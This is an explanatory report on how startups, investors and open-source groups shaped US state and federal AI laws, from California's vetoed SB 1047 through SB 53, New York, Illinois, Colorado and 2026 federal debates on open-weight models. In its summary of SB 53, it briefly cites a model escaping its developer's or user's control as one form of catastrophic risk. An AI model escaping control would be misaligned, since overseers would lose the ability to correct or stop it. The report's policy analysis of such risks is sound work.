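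SMEs that answered the Commission's consultation in autumn 2025 asked mainly for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law, but ACT thinks legal changes are mostly what they got. A platform with guidance on training staff is coming, but ACT doesn't consider it the compliance toolkit it wanted. ACT also warns that there are too few certification bodies for the high-risk systems that will need assessment, and that a later deadline doesn't make compliance cheaper.

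## What part did startups and open-source developers play in the defeat of California's SB 1047?

In 2024, small firms and open-source groups campaigned against the whole of California's SB 1047, and the governor vetoed it. In Europe, they won relief within a law that passed.

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. The Assembly passed an amended version 48 to 16 in August, and the Senate then accepted it 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

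### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. It also covered a model that someone made by fine-tuning a covered one, meaning training it further on new data, if that took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of 10^26 operations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis of the bill. The developer of a covered model had to:

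- write a safety and security protocol before training began, publish it with redactions and follow it;
- protect the model from theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down;
- assess before using or releasing the model whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

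Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The attorney general could sue a developer that failed to take reasonable care. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the model's computing power, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million.

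### The startup campaign

Trade groups for the largest technology companies opposed SB 1047 from February, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, but startups became vocal only around May. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) listed "a host of tech companies" among the bill's supporters.

On 21 June Y Combinator published a letter against the bill signed by more than 140 founders, as reported in *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). Their companies worked in fields such as healthcare and finance, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Most such companies build on other people's models, and the bill had since its first draft excluded "an application developer using sourced models" from its duties.

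Wiener answered on 1 July with *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), and told Fortune that he hadn't appreciated "how toxic the division is". On 2 August Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied in a 14-page letter from its chief legal officer. The firm said it had more than $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 AI developers. Its letter is the fullest statement of the startups' case, and several of its claims can be checked against the bill's text.

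### The claim that founders could go to jail

Opponents warned that founders could go to prison for failing to foresee how someone would misuse their models. The warning had some basis in the draft introduced in February, which let a developer escape most of the bill's duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. By 16 April the Legislature had extended the perjury rule to the yearly certificates of compliance.

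But perjury means knowingly swearing to something false. The April text also protected a developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith, if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model. Andreessen Horowitz conceded that perjury requires purposeful conduct. It still objected that officers would have to swear to judgements about uncertain risks, which would burden startups more than large companies with "armies of lawyers". But a startup would have faced this burden only if it spent more than $100 million training one model.

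Wiener removed the perjury rule in August. The amended bill created no new crime, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. A knowingly false statement to the attorney general could still have broken existing law.

### The claim that it would reach startups and fine-tuners

Andreessen Horowitz called the $100 million line "largely meaningless" because many AI startups had raised more than that to train models. But the line applied to the computing cost of a single training run, not to money raised over several years, so few of those startups would have crossed it. The firm also said that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4 were already above the bill's threshold. It had used the figure of 3 × 10^25 operations, which applied only to fine-tuning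 a model that the bill already covered. All three models came from large companies, and none had reached the 10^26 operations that the bill set for newly trained models.

The letter also predicted that the bill would soon cover many startups as computing got cheaper, just as the supercomputer export limits of the 1990s would now cover a smartphone. This was a good argument against the February draft, which had no cost condition and also covered any model that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. By early June Wiener had added the $100 million condition and dropped the performance clause. After that, falling prices helped startups, because the bill would no longer cover a model trained with 10^26 operations once the computing cost less than $100 million. The Assembly committee thought legislators might one day have to close that gap.

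The firm claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. This misread the bill, which placed its duties on the "developer". Since June, that term had meant someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one with more than a set amount of computing power. A startup that adapted Llama for a law firm would have had no duties, and Meta would have remained responsible for the adapted copy.

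Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research lab Answer.AI, raised a better objection to that arrangement when he pointed out that a little fine-tuning can change a model completely. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) gives the example of Dolphin, a version of the Chinese model Qwen 2. After fine-tuning that took about 0.03% as long as the original training, Dolphin answered questions about Taiwan and Xinjiang in ways Qwen 2's developer would never have allowed. Wiener was then proposing to hold the original developer responsible for a modified model until someone had added 25% of the computing power used in the original training.

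The committee moved the fine-tuning threshold to 3 × 10^25 operations but admitted it was unclear whether any developer could guarantee safety up to that point. GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI said fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after about 200,000, or 65 million times fewer. The objection was sound, but it mainly helped the few companies that could train a covered model and give it away, which in 2024 meant Meta.

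The August amendments added the $10 million condition for fine-tuning, which made little immediate difference. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, so anyone above the computing threshold was also above the cost threshold. The condition mattered more for the future, because a state agency could lower the computing threshold from 2027 but could not change the $10 million. The drafting was also careless. Read literally, the final text excluded copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million from the list of a covered model's derivatives, so the rules on derivatives would have missed the cheap modifications that had worried the committee.

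### The claim that it would make open release impossible

The bill required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which opponents called a kill switch. The February draft defined this as stopping every copy and derivative of a model within the control "of a person", but did not specify which person. Developers cannot take back weights that others have downloaded, so those who released their weights openly might have been unable to comply.

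A revision in early June tried to exempt copies under open licences, but the California Chamber of Commerce called its wording hard to interpret. The committee then limited the duty on derivatives to those "controlled by a developer". In August, Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the clause on the covered model lacked those words. The firm was right, but the omission mattered little because the bill counted an unmodified downloaded copy as a derivative. The final text still added the missing words.

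According to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li argued that startups and academics would hesitate to build on models that someone else could switch off. Under the bill's final wording, startups that used OpenAI's models over the internet faced this risk, but those that ran downloaded weights on their own machines did not. Even without the bill, OpenAI could cut off a startup's access to its models.

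Howard objected to more than the shutdown clause. He distinguished releasing a model, which means handing over the weights, from deploying it in a working product, and wanted the law to cover only deployment. He argued that weights are a list of numbers and do no harm until someone builds a system with them. He then turned this technical argument into an underdog one, saying that rules on release would not hurt OpenAI and other companies that release little, but do "quite the opposite."

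The bill covered both hosted and open models, so OpenAI would have had to assess a model before offering it as a service, but the rules would still have been harder on open developers. A company that keeps its weights can filter requests, watch for abuse and ban users, and it could cite those safeguards when arguing that the remaining risk was reasonable. A company that publishes its weights loses those controls. Large open models would have remained legal unless they posed an unreasonable risk of a critical harm, a much narrower restriction than Howard predicted when he said the bill could "entirely block" them. But Meta would have had to make that judgement under the attorney general's oversight, and might have chosen to stop publishing its largest models. Startups that relied on Llama had a real interest in that decision, even though the bill gave them no duties.

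The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who supported the bill, accepted that open models have benefits. But he said that releasing one could cause irreversible harm, and that banning illegal use in the terms of service would not prevent it.

Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that the bill required developers to prove that their models could not possibly be used for the listed harms. Lovely replies in *Lies and deception* that the bill "only ever asked for 'reasonable assurance'". This slightly understates the requirements, since the February version exempted a model only if its developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that it had a hazardous capability or would come close to having one. But a developer that failed this test could still train its model with safeguards, so the bill never demanded proof.

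### The claim that it would entrench incumbents

Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the certificates would end up "handicapping entrepreneurs and open source projects to the benefit of big tech". Google, Meta and OpenAI nevertheless all opposed the bill. According to Kohler, the bill's large opponents predicted that regulating development rather than harmful uses would hold back innovation and weaken American competitiveness. OpenAI added that national security risks were a matter for the federal government.

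Anthropic and Elon Musk, whose company xAI the bill would also have covered, were the exceptions. Anthropic first asked for changes, and after winning several of them, it said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. It still found parts of the bill "concerning or ambiguous to us", according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

SB 1047 would have imposed liability without requiring a licence. Defenders of the moat theory could argue that incumbents want licences and dislike liability because it costs them money, but even if that is true, the bill would not have given incumbents a moat.

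One provision of the original bill would have helped small firms against large ones by requiring developers of covered models and operators of large computing clusters to publish uniform prices and barring them from discriminating between customers. Wiener removed the provision in August after complaints from "startups and larger companies", according to Calvin. The bill also included a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that Wiener said would let startups and researchers take part in developing large models, but the veto ended it.

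### The amendments and the objections they answered

| Change | When | Objection it answered |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million cost condition added | By early June | Cheaper computing would bring startups within the bill |
| Exemption that developers had to claim before training removed | June | The Chamber of Commerce said nobody could test a model that did not exist yet |
| Shutdown limited to copies the developer controls | June, completed in August | Open developers cannot switch off other people's copies |
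| $10 million line for fine-tuning added | August | Small firms that adapt open models might become "developers" |
| Perjury rule removed | August | Founders could face criminal charges |
| Frontier Model Division, a proposed new agency, removed | August | The state would gain too much power and bureaucracy |
| Fines limited to cases of harm or imminent threat | August | The state could punish a developer before anything had gone wrong |
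| "Reasonable assurance" replaced with "reasonable care" | August | Nobody can give assurances about an unpredictable technology |

Startups and open-source developers probably deserve credit for the shutdown and fine-tuning changes. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) quotes a statement in which Wiener said he had made earlier changes for "the unique needs of the open source community". It also credits the August package largely to Anthropic, a company the bill would have regulated. In July, Anthropic had asked for the bill to drop the new agency and most enforcement before harm occurred. Andreessen Horowitz also attacked the agency, so both may have contributed to its removal.

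Some changes made the bill stricter. In June, the committee made outside audits compulsory instead of optional, and legislators later moved the starting date from 2028 to 2026.

Few opponents changed their minds after the amendments. From the New World, a newsletter hostile to the bill, said Wiener had eliminated the agency "in name only". This was partly right, because the amended bill moved the power to update the computing thresholds and write rules for auditors to an existing agency, under a nine-member board that included someone from the open-source community. But it dropped the old agency's role in collecting certificates and fees. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged on 19 August that the amendments had improved the bill but still found "substantial problems" with its basic design.

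### Newsom's veto message

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* to the Senate, Newsom (2024) did not list the cost to startups among his reasons, and he did not mention open-source developers, incumbents or founders. His main complaint was that the bill regulated models by their cost and computing power instead of their actual risks. He wrote that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it covered.

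The startups had argued that the bill would cover too many small developers, while Newsom objected that it covered none of them. A bill written to satisfy him on this point would have put duties on some of the companies that signed Y Combinator's letter. Whether or not small models really are as dangerous as large ones, his reasoning does not support exempting small firms. AB 2013, one of the AI bills he had signed that month, requires generative AI developers of any size to publish a summary of their training data.

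Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. The second complaint is misleading because the bill gave the developer one set of duties for the model, and gave none to a restaurant that used the model to take bookings. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a line-by-line commentary on the veto message, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the developer's duties as mostly having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

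The complaint about uses does resemble the arguments of the bill's opponents. Andrew Ng had argued that lawmakers should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology, as they would regulate a blender rather than the electric motor inside it. Howard, Andreessen Horowitz, Google and Meta said much the same, and a company of any size could make the argument equally well.

Senator Wiener's office replied that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Wiener had a point. The sentence about dangerous small models in Newsom's veto message ends with a warning about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public, and Newsom did not explain how a law could cover more models while restricting innovation less.

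### Startups' influence on the governor

Newsom's veto message may not contain all his reasons. On 17 September, twelve days before the veto, he said in a public conversation with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that he worried about the bill's chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers. This is the best evidence that their campaign reached him. He raised their objection a month after the bill was amended to address it.

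Venture investors also pressed Governor Newsom directly, and the National Venture Capital Association's *Request for Veto* (2024) reached him in mid-September. But many others were pressing him too. The large developers wanted a veto, and several members of Congress from his own party opposed the bill, including Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. Lofgren argued that the science of AI safety was too undeveloped to write into law, which is closer to Newsom's demand for "empirical evidence and science" in his veto message than anything the startups said.

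The bill passed both houses of the legislature by large majorities despite the startups' three-month letter campaign. The campaign did help to change the text, and it gave politicians who disliked the bill a more sympathetic group to defend than Google and Meta. It is impossible to know whether Newsom would have signed the bill without the campaign, since opposition from the large companies and Pelosi might have been enough for a veto.

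On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li and other academics would analyse the risks of leading models for the state. Li had opposed the bill and just launched a startup, World Labs, with Andreessen Horowitz among its investors. A year later Newsom signed Wiener's narrower successor, SB 53, which, like SB 1047, covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

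## How do state AI laws passed since 2024 treat small firms?

California Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have put the same duties on every developer it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that puts a few duties on anyone who trains a frontier model and many more on those with large revenues. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same design. Colorado, which passed a different kind of law, gave small firms relief at first and later removed it.

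### The two thresholds in SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text, which defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls or that share a controlling owner with it. A small laboratory inside a large group therefore counts as large, but a startup in which a large company holds a minority stake usually does not.

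Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must:

- publish a short transparency report with each new model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the developer;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk;
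- not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

A large frontier developer must also:

- write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it measures and reduces catastrophic risk, and review it every year;
- add summaries of its risk assessments to each transparency report, including how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months;
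- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

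SB 53's lighter duties for smaller frontier developers take very little work. The report would fit on a page, and a developer may include it in the model card, the fact sheet that usually accompanies a new model. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. A smaller one that published no report would break the law without risking that fine, though an employee it punished for speaking up could sue. SB 53 does not require smaller developers to test whether their models could help someone build a weapon.

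### Where the revenue threshold came from

The bill's sponsors were advocacy groups that wanted AI regulation, including Economic Security California Action and Encode, rather than startups (California Legislature, 2025). The Assembly settled the final rules for large developers in amendments of 5 September 2025, near the end of the session. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill and led to the removal of safety and liability provisions. Large companies also benefited from those cuts.

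One of the Legislature's findings is that California should watch the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But the compute threshold already excludes those companies. The finding gives no reason for the revenue threshold, which protects companies at the frontier that do not yet earn much.

Companies with little revenue can still be rich. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion within a year without a product to sell. Andreessen Horowitz was one of its investors. If the company trained a model with more than 10^26 operations before it had significant sales, it would have only the lighter duties. The law ignores how much a company has raised and spent, which addresses Perault's complaint that a tiny AI company can look big on paper. But ignoring that money fits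 badly with the law's description of large frontier developers as "well-resourced".

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to study frontier AI. They doubted that a developer's size was a good basis for deciding whom to regulate, since a company with few employees can build a very capable model. The Legislature partly allowed for this. In another SB 53 finding, it accepted that smaller companies' models may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, after hearing from the open-source community and others. Legislators would have to pass any change.

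Investors who had campaigned against SB 1047 still objected to SB 53 despite its threshold. When Newsom signed SB 53, Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged that it took account of startups' needs, but objected that it regulated how companies develop the technology, which he thought could squeeze out startups and entrench the largest firms. The law applies to a startup only if it has a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so his objection is better read as a worry about later laws.

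### New York's change of tests

New York's RAISE Act originally measured size by spending. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, and any model distilled from one. Its duties applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on one such model and more than $100 million in total.

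Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on condition that legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law, which she signed on 27 March 2026, copies California's definitions almost word for word. It drops both cost tests and the distillation clause, and defines large developers by a revenue threshold of $500 million.

Hochul is the person who clearly sought these changes, and most of them bring the law into line with California's. The startups' complaint may have helped, since critics such as Anthropic's Jack Clark had warned that the draft could hurt smaller companies. But the amendments went well beyond that complaint, and most of the relief went to the largest developers:

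- They no longer need a yearly outside audit.
- They no longer face a ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
- Their maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

A lab with $400 million in revenue and $150 million in computing costs gained more from the revision than Google did, because the lab once had all of the original duties and now has only the light ones. A startup with ten employees gained nothing, because neither version covered it.

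Removing the distillation clause did not help startups. A startup that spent a few million dollars distilling a strong model would have been far below the $100 million total, so even the original law would not have bound it. The clause could have applied only to a company that had already spent heavily on frontier models and then distilled a strong one cheaply from another, and removing it took away a safeguard against companies doing that.

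New York also differs from California in exempting the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research. The state requires large developers to register with the Department of Financial Services and pay a fee towards its costs, and the department may consider further reporting rules. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Illinois and compulsory audits

Illinois requires large developers to undergo the audit that New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), large developers must register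 from January 2027, and from January 2028 they must publish a framework and pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.

Legislators amended the bill to meet concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the Secure AI Project and the state's emergency management agency. The changes clarified who may conduct an audit and how to protect trade secrets, moved the start date from 2027 to 2028, and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens. The concerns were about how large companies would comply. Legislators took the threshold that spared smaller companies from an existing one in California.

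A company whose revenue passes $500 million has to meet the framework, risk summary, registration fee and audit requirements all at once. The added burden is small for companies of that size, unlike the burden French rules impose at 50 employees. Even an audit costing $1 million would take only 0.2% of revenue at the threshold, and few companies would turn away customers to avoid that.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers will offer their most advanced models in all three states. The laws remain in force unless Congress overrides them.

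### Three developers under the state laws

Suppose two labs have each spent more than $100 million training a model with more than 10^26 operations. One had $400 million in revenue last year and the other $600 million. A third firm, with $20 million in revenue, has distilled a strong model for $3 million.

| Law | Lab with $400 million | Lab with $600 million | Firm that distils |
|---|---|---|---|
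| California | Basic transparency report; incident reports within 15 days | Also a framework, risk summaries and fines of up to $1 million | No duties |
| New York, as first signed | All duties, including a yearly audit | All duties, including a yearly audit | No duties |
| New York, from 2027 | Basic transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours | Also a framework, risk summaries, registration and a fee | No duties |
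| Illinois | Basic transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours | Also registration and a fee from 2027, and a framework and yearly audit from 2028 | No duties |

The two labs may have equally capable models, and the law distinguishes them only by the previous year's revenue. If the first lab's revenue grew by more than a quarter, it would have the heavier duties the following year.

The distiller avoids these duties because its own training run uses far fewer than 10^26 operations. Even DeepSeek's V3 used only about a thirtieth of that. On a plain reading, the laws don't count the computation behind the stronger model whose outputs the firm used. Large firms can benefit from this gap too, because the duties attach to frontier models. If Google distils one of its frontier models into a cheaper one that takes less than 10^26 operations to train, these laws require no transparency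 report for the cheaper model.

Under California's law, a startup does not become a frontier developer just by fine-tuning a very large open model. The California, New York and Illinois laws all count the computing power used in the original training run together with that of any later modification, but California's definition covers only developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version that predates the final text, is less clear but probably means the same. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the New York law covers them.

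SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models, and its definition of deploying a model includes letting others copy and modify it. A company that publishes a frontier model's weights therefore has the same duties as one that keeps them private. These duties have caused much less trouble than SB 1047's shutdown clause did, because a developer can test a model and publish a report before releasing the weights.

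The revenue threshold will matter more as more developers cross the compute threshold. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a few models exceed 10^26 operations, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### Colorado's relief for employers with fewer than 50 staff

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, SB 24-205, regulated the use of AI in decisions about jobs, loans, schooling and other important matters, so it applied even to companies that had never trained a model. Anyone who deployed a high-risk system had to run a risk-management programme, assess the system's impact and publish a statement about its use.

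The law excused deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from those three duties if they did not train the system on their own data, used it as its developer intended and passed on any impact assessment the developer had done. They still had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, disclose their use of the system to the people affected and explain unfavorable decisions to them. A startup that built and sold such a system got no relief as a developer, however small it was.

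Governor Jared Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the Colorado AI Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A month later, he, the attorney general and the bill's main sponsor promised in an open letter to focus on developers of high-risk systems rather than the smaller companies that deploy them. The underdog argument therefore reached the people who could change the law, even though the law already had a small-business exemption.

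Polis formed a working group to propose revisions, and legislators postponed the law. Businesses of all sizes kept objecting. Then Elon Musk's xAI, a large company, asked a federal court to block the law, and the attorney general agreed to delay enforcement. Both houses passed a replacement, SB 26-189, by large majorities, and Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

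The replacement contains no relief for deployers with fewer than 50 staff, probably because it removed nearly everything they had been excused from. It abolished risk-management programmes and impact assessments for deployers of every size, and a prominent public notice, which can be a link, now covers much of what the website statement did. The remaining duties are mostly ones small deployers already had, such as telling people about the system and explaining its part in an unfavourable decision. A rejected job applicant has the same interest in an explanation whatever the employer's size.

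Under the new law, an employer with 30 staff and one with 300 that use the same software to rank job applicants share several duties. Both must give notice, send an explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision, correct wrong data, offer human review as far as is commercially reasonable, and keep records for three years. The larger employer no longer needs a risk programme or an impact assessment, which were the expensive requirements and from which the smaller one was already exempt. The smaller employer gains mainly from the end of the general duty of care and, until 2030, from a chance to fix most violations within 60 days before the attorney general sues.

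The change to Colorado's law left small employers somewhat better off, but they lost their advantage over larger ones. Startups and small businesses may have supplied the sympathetic case for the change, but medium-sized and large firms got most of the benefit.

### Exemptions for open-source software

State lawmakers have also exempted some open-source developers because of limits on what those developers can control. California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age at account setup and to pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do that, but volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, the best-known open-source operating system, and some of these have no central user accounts. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, explains that the law also seemed to cover people who had merely contributed code to an operating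 system or app.

After Linux developers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised the problem, the act's author, Assembly member Buffy Wicks, introduced a correction, AB 1856, in February 2026. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 69 to 0 in late August, according to CyberInsider (2026), and then awaited Newsom's signature. The bill excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. It also clarifies that the rules cover finished consumer software, not its components. Colorado included a similar exemption in its own age-attestation law.

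Slater concludes from this that duties should depend on what a person knows and controls, and he does not think software should be exempt from regulation just because it is open. A company that runs user accounts can check ages through them, but a volunteer project without accounts cannot. The argument does not depend on size, so it would apply equally to a large non-profit with the same structure.

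AB 1856 doesn't quite follow the principle, because its exemption depends on the software's licence rather than on who controls the accounts. Novaknown's *California’s ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) points out that the bill exempts an entity that distributes even one qualifying system or application. Microsoft and Google both publish some open-source software, so they could try to claim the exemption even for Windows or Android. A court might well reject that reading, since it would defeat the purpose of the act. Legislators could have avoided the question by exempting specific software instead of its distributor.

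California's AI Transparency Act, which makes developers help people recognise AI-generated images, video and audio, also led to a dispute over control. The act required developers to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer had left out the required labels, according to the National Law Review. A draft of SB 1000, a 2026 bill to amend the act, would have cut the deadline to 72 hours when a known licensee had modified the system so that it no longer complied.

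GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs objected that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable, which is why other developers can safely build on the code. Kühn (2026), writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends free software, replied that they had misdescribed such licences and that the AI systems in question were not free software anyway. He is right that some free licences, including the widely used GNU General Public License, end when a user breaks their terms. The coalition was more accurate about licences such as Apache, whose copyright permission is expressly irrevocable. Because a free-software non-profit disagreed with companies speaking for open source, lawmakers could not treat either side as speaking for all open-source developers.

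Newsom signed SB 1000 on 30 September 2026. It rewrote the rules on licensees in California's AI transparency act and removed the threshold that had protected small developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The act had covered only generative systems with more than one million monthly users. It now covers any generative system publicly accessible in California, so the developer of an image generator with 5,000 users has to meet its labelling rules.

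## What have startups and open-source groups won in Washington?

On 30 July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised the federal government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them. The government has mostly followed that advice, even when a Chinese open model caught up with the best American ones in 2026. Startups and their investors have had less success with their other main request, a federal law that overrides state AI rules.

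### The 2024 advice on open-weight models

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked for the NTIA's study of powerful models, with tens of billions of parameters, whose weights anyone can download. The agency received more than 330 comments, from volunteer groups such as EleutherAI and from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. Most of the comments supported open models, as the lawyers Meyer and Tsang write in *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* (2024).

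The agency weighed the marginal risk of publishing a model's weights against the benefits of open models, such as wider access and more innovation, and found too little evidence to justify restrictions. It proposed that the government collect and evaluate evidence, then act on it, possibly by limiting access to some models. It also said the government might intervene where the harm occurs, for example in cybersecurity, instead of controlling the weights.

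This was a clear win for open-source developers, but it wasn't based on their size, and it protected Meta's largest models as much as a volunteer's small one.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but his administration was even friendlier to open models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged them partly because startups can build on them without depending on a company that keeps its model closed. The plan thus included a version of the underdog argument a year before the startups' letter on Chinese models.

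### Kimi K3 and the letters of July 2026

Neither document had dealt with an open model that was both foreign and as good as the leading American models. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tests. By 20 July there was talk in Washington of curbs on Chinese models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable and trained K3 on Nvidia servers it was not allowed to have. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could "sanction" companies that steal American intellectual property. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry into whether Chinese firms were obtaining restricted chips.

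The NTIA's test does not address these accusations of theft and smuggling, because a model might be stolen and still add no marginal risk.

On 22 July the Little Tech Association sent its letters to Trump, Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on behalf of nearly 200 startups. Its director, Harry Godfrey, asked for "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer", according to The Next Web. He meant the lightest measures that would address real security concerns without raising costs or cutting off access.

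Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies published their own letter. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it in his first tweet, according to Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did not sign at first, though OpenAI did later. The startups had written about Chinese models, whereas the larger companies asked policymakers to avoid broad restrictions on open-weight models in general, according to Miller's *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* (2026). They also argued that open weights can improve security, an argument that companies of any size can make.

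Huang spent part of the following week in Washington, where he met Trump, Lutnick and Bessent. The startups' letters may have had some effect, but Huang, who runs one of the world's most valuable companies, was making much the same request in person.

It is hard to know what these efforts prevented. A White House official called reports of a ban "baseless speculation" and said nobody had seriously discussed a blanket one. But officials had considered narrower measures. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* describes a possible 2025 executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Microsoft might have been able to accept that liability, but startups with a few months of cash could not have, so the order would have driven many of them to closed models even without a ban.

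The Commerce Department had also considered adding Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which bars American suppliers from selling to listed organisations without a licence. A committee of several agencies approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies in 2025, but the administration held off because it feared a clash with Beijing, as Stan reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). The report is dated 17 June, five weeks before the startups wrote, so on this measure, at least, the administration had already held off for a different reason.

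### The August framework for reviewing frontier models

The most concrete federal concession to open models is their exclusion from a voluntary review of advanced models before release. Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 telling officials to set up the review. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order largely as a cybersecurity measure. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with each model. Trump delayed signing it after industry objections, including from the venture capitalist David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and the final order cut the period to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

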